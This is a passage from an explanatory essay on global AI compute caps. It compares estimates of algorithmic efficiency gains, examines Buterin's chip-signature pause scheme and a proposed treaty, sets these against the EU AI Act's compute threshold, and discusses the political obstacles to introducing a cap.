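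Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of about 1.6-fold a year for models with the same data and size, but this leaves out improvements that a cap would still allow. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold, but focuses mainly on the cost of running models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how much less computing power later models need to match an earlier model.

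| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until a 10²⁵ cap allows what 10²⁶ allowed before |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1 year (3.3 years to 7 months) |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months |

The evidence behind these figures is thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found yearly gains from twofold to 400-fold. The median was about tenfold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

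A cap might also slow the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past progress to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If future gains also depend on ever larger runs, a cap would delay or prevent some of them.

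But developers could still use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP already exist, so developers under a lower cap could still distill them. A cap far below the current frontier may therefore lose its effect especially fast at first.

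The fifth premise is the weakest of the five. Even if every government complied, a fixed cap would allow more dangerous models each year.

### Buterin's pause button

Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes limiting chips instead of training runs. He would support this only if legal liability for AI's harms were not enough. In an emergency, the "soft pause" would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years to give people time to prepare. It would exempt consumer devices.

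In one version, every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets the chip run only if three international bodies each provide a new signature every week. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties. Any one of them can start a pause by refusing to sign, and the pause ends only when all three agree. If each body independently has a 0.8 probability of agreeing to end the pause, it ends with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51.

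This protects a pause well against pressure to end it early, but a mistaken decision or clerical failure at any one body could also stop most of the world's AI. The three bodies would have to issue 156 signatures a year. If each signature had a one in a thousand chance of arriving late, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. The bodies would probably automate their signatures to avoid this, and a pause would then depend on someone being willing to switch the automation off.

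The permission is all-or-nothing because the signatures don't identify any particular chip. They allow any chip to run that week, and anyone who receives them can pass them on. The three bodies therefore cannot keep an army's chips running while they stop everyone else's. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their own forces from ordinary safety laws. Governments could add such exemptions one by one to a legal order to shut down data centres.

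The scheme meets the first premise better than the treaty does, since three bodies must consent before the chips restart. It has more trouble with the second premise, because the owner of a paused chip would want to get round the rules, as miners got round the limits on Nvidia's graphics cards. Each chip would check signatures much as a full node checks blocks, but people run full nodes because they want the rules to hold. A government could also order chips without the component, and chips already in use do not have it.

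The pressure to end a pause would be enormous, because the pause would shut down most existing AI services as well as new training. Efficiency gains would also make it less effective over time. If efficiency kept improving tenfold a year, it would cancel a 90% cut in computing power after one year and a 99% cut after two. In practice the gains would slow down, because researchers need chips for experiments. Buterin himself calls the pause a stopgap and expects that tasks requiring a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

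### Why the treaty would have to keep tightening

Scher and colleagues know that their cap would become less effective over time. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell tenfold each year, their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²³ after one year and 10²² after two to keep blocking equally capable models.

This would soon undermine the inspections too. Suppose someone owns 16 H100 chips, the most the treaty allows without monitoring, and each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of tenfold annual gains, they could get the same result with 10²² FLOP, which would take about two weeks. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks the whole approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous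 model.

The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

This becomes much harder once AI systems can do the research themselves, and the treaty lets existing models keep running. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research accelerated itself with no additional chips or people. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. The model omits the need for chips to train new models and run experiments, which the treaty would restrict, so it probably overstates the danger under a cap. Still, the result suggests that a limit on training alone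 might not be enough.

Small-block supporters could win by doing nothing, but delay in lowering a compute cap helps opponents of the cap. Each year that the council fails to lower it, developers can lawfully train more capable models. If two governments must both approve a cut every year, and each independently does so with probability 0.9, the chance that they approve five cuts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

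The treaty could instead lower the cap automatically unless the council voted against the reduction. But Ethereum's difficulty bomb also tightened automatically, and Ethereum's users postponed it six times. An automatic schedule helps only if enough people still want the limit once it starts to constrain them.

### The EU's threshold is not a cap

The EU's AI Act also contains a FLOP threshold, but exceeding it gives the developer extra duties rather than triggering a ban. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk. One of these duties is to notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to *Systemic Risk*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

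The Commission gained power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a developer that fulfils its duties may train a model of any size without waiting for the EU to raise the threshold. The threshold's survival is therefore little evidence of whether a real cap would last.

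The EU's compute threshold does show how slowly a regulator may correct a number. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models now covers many. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to revise the figure when technology changes, but the text of 27 July still sets it at 10²⁵.

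An outdated cap could do more harm than an outdated threshold, which mainly creates some paperwork for companies. The cap could block useful models or allow dangerous ones, and the United States and China would have to agree on how to correct it.

### Getting a cap in the first place

Rules that are hard to remove are usually also hard to introduce. When supporters tried to introduce a new data limit on Bitcoin in 2026, almost every miner stayed with the existing rules. Advocates of compute caps have the same problem. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but three years later no such cap exists.

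Weaker proposals have also met resistance. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on building large data centres. Buterin replied that it would be more effective to prepare a way of cutting computing power at a critical moment, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025). In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause AI development, which *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes as a safety measure.

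Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety, which would be a much smaller step than a compute cap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports the idea but the United States opposes international regulation. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". A compute cap needs the American government's support more than any other government's except China's.

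Bitcoin's limit avoided this difficulty because Nakamoto added it in 2010, when one person could still change the rules and blocks were nearly empty. Governments could copy the timing by setting a cap well above current training runs. If the largest runs were at 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2026 and keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10²⁸ in late 2028. A cap at that level would not restrict developers until then. However, it might take effect too late, because nobody knows whether models trained with less than 10²⁸ FLOP will be safe.

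Barnett suggests preparing for a cap before setting one. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would cost far less than a halt and would make a later cap easier to enforce. They would not stop efficiency gains, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Even if governments recover some smuggled chips, researchers will still know how to train models more efficiently.
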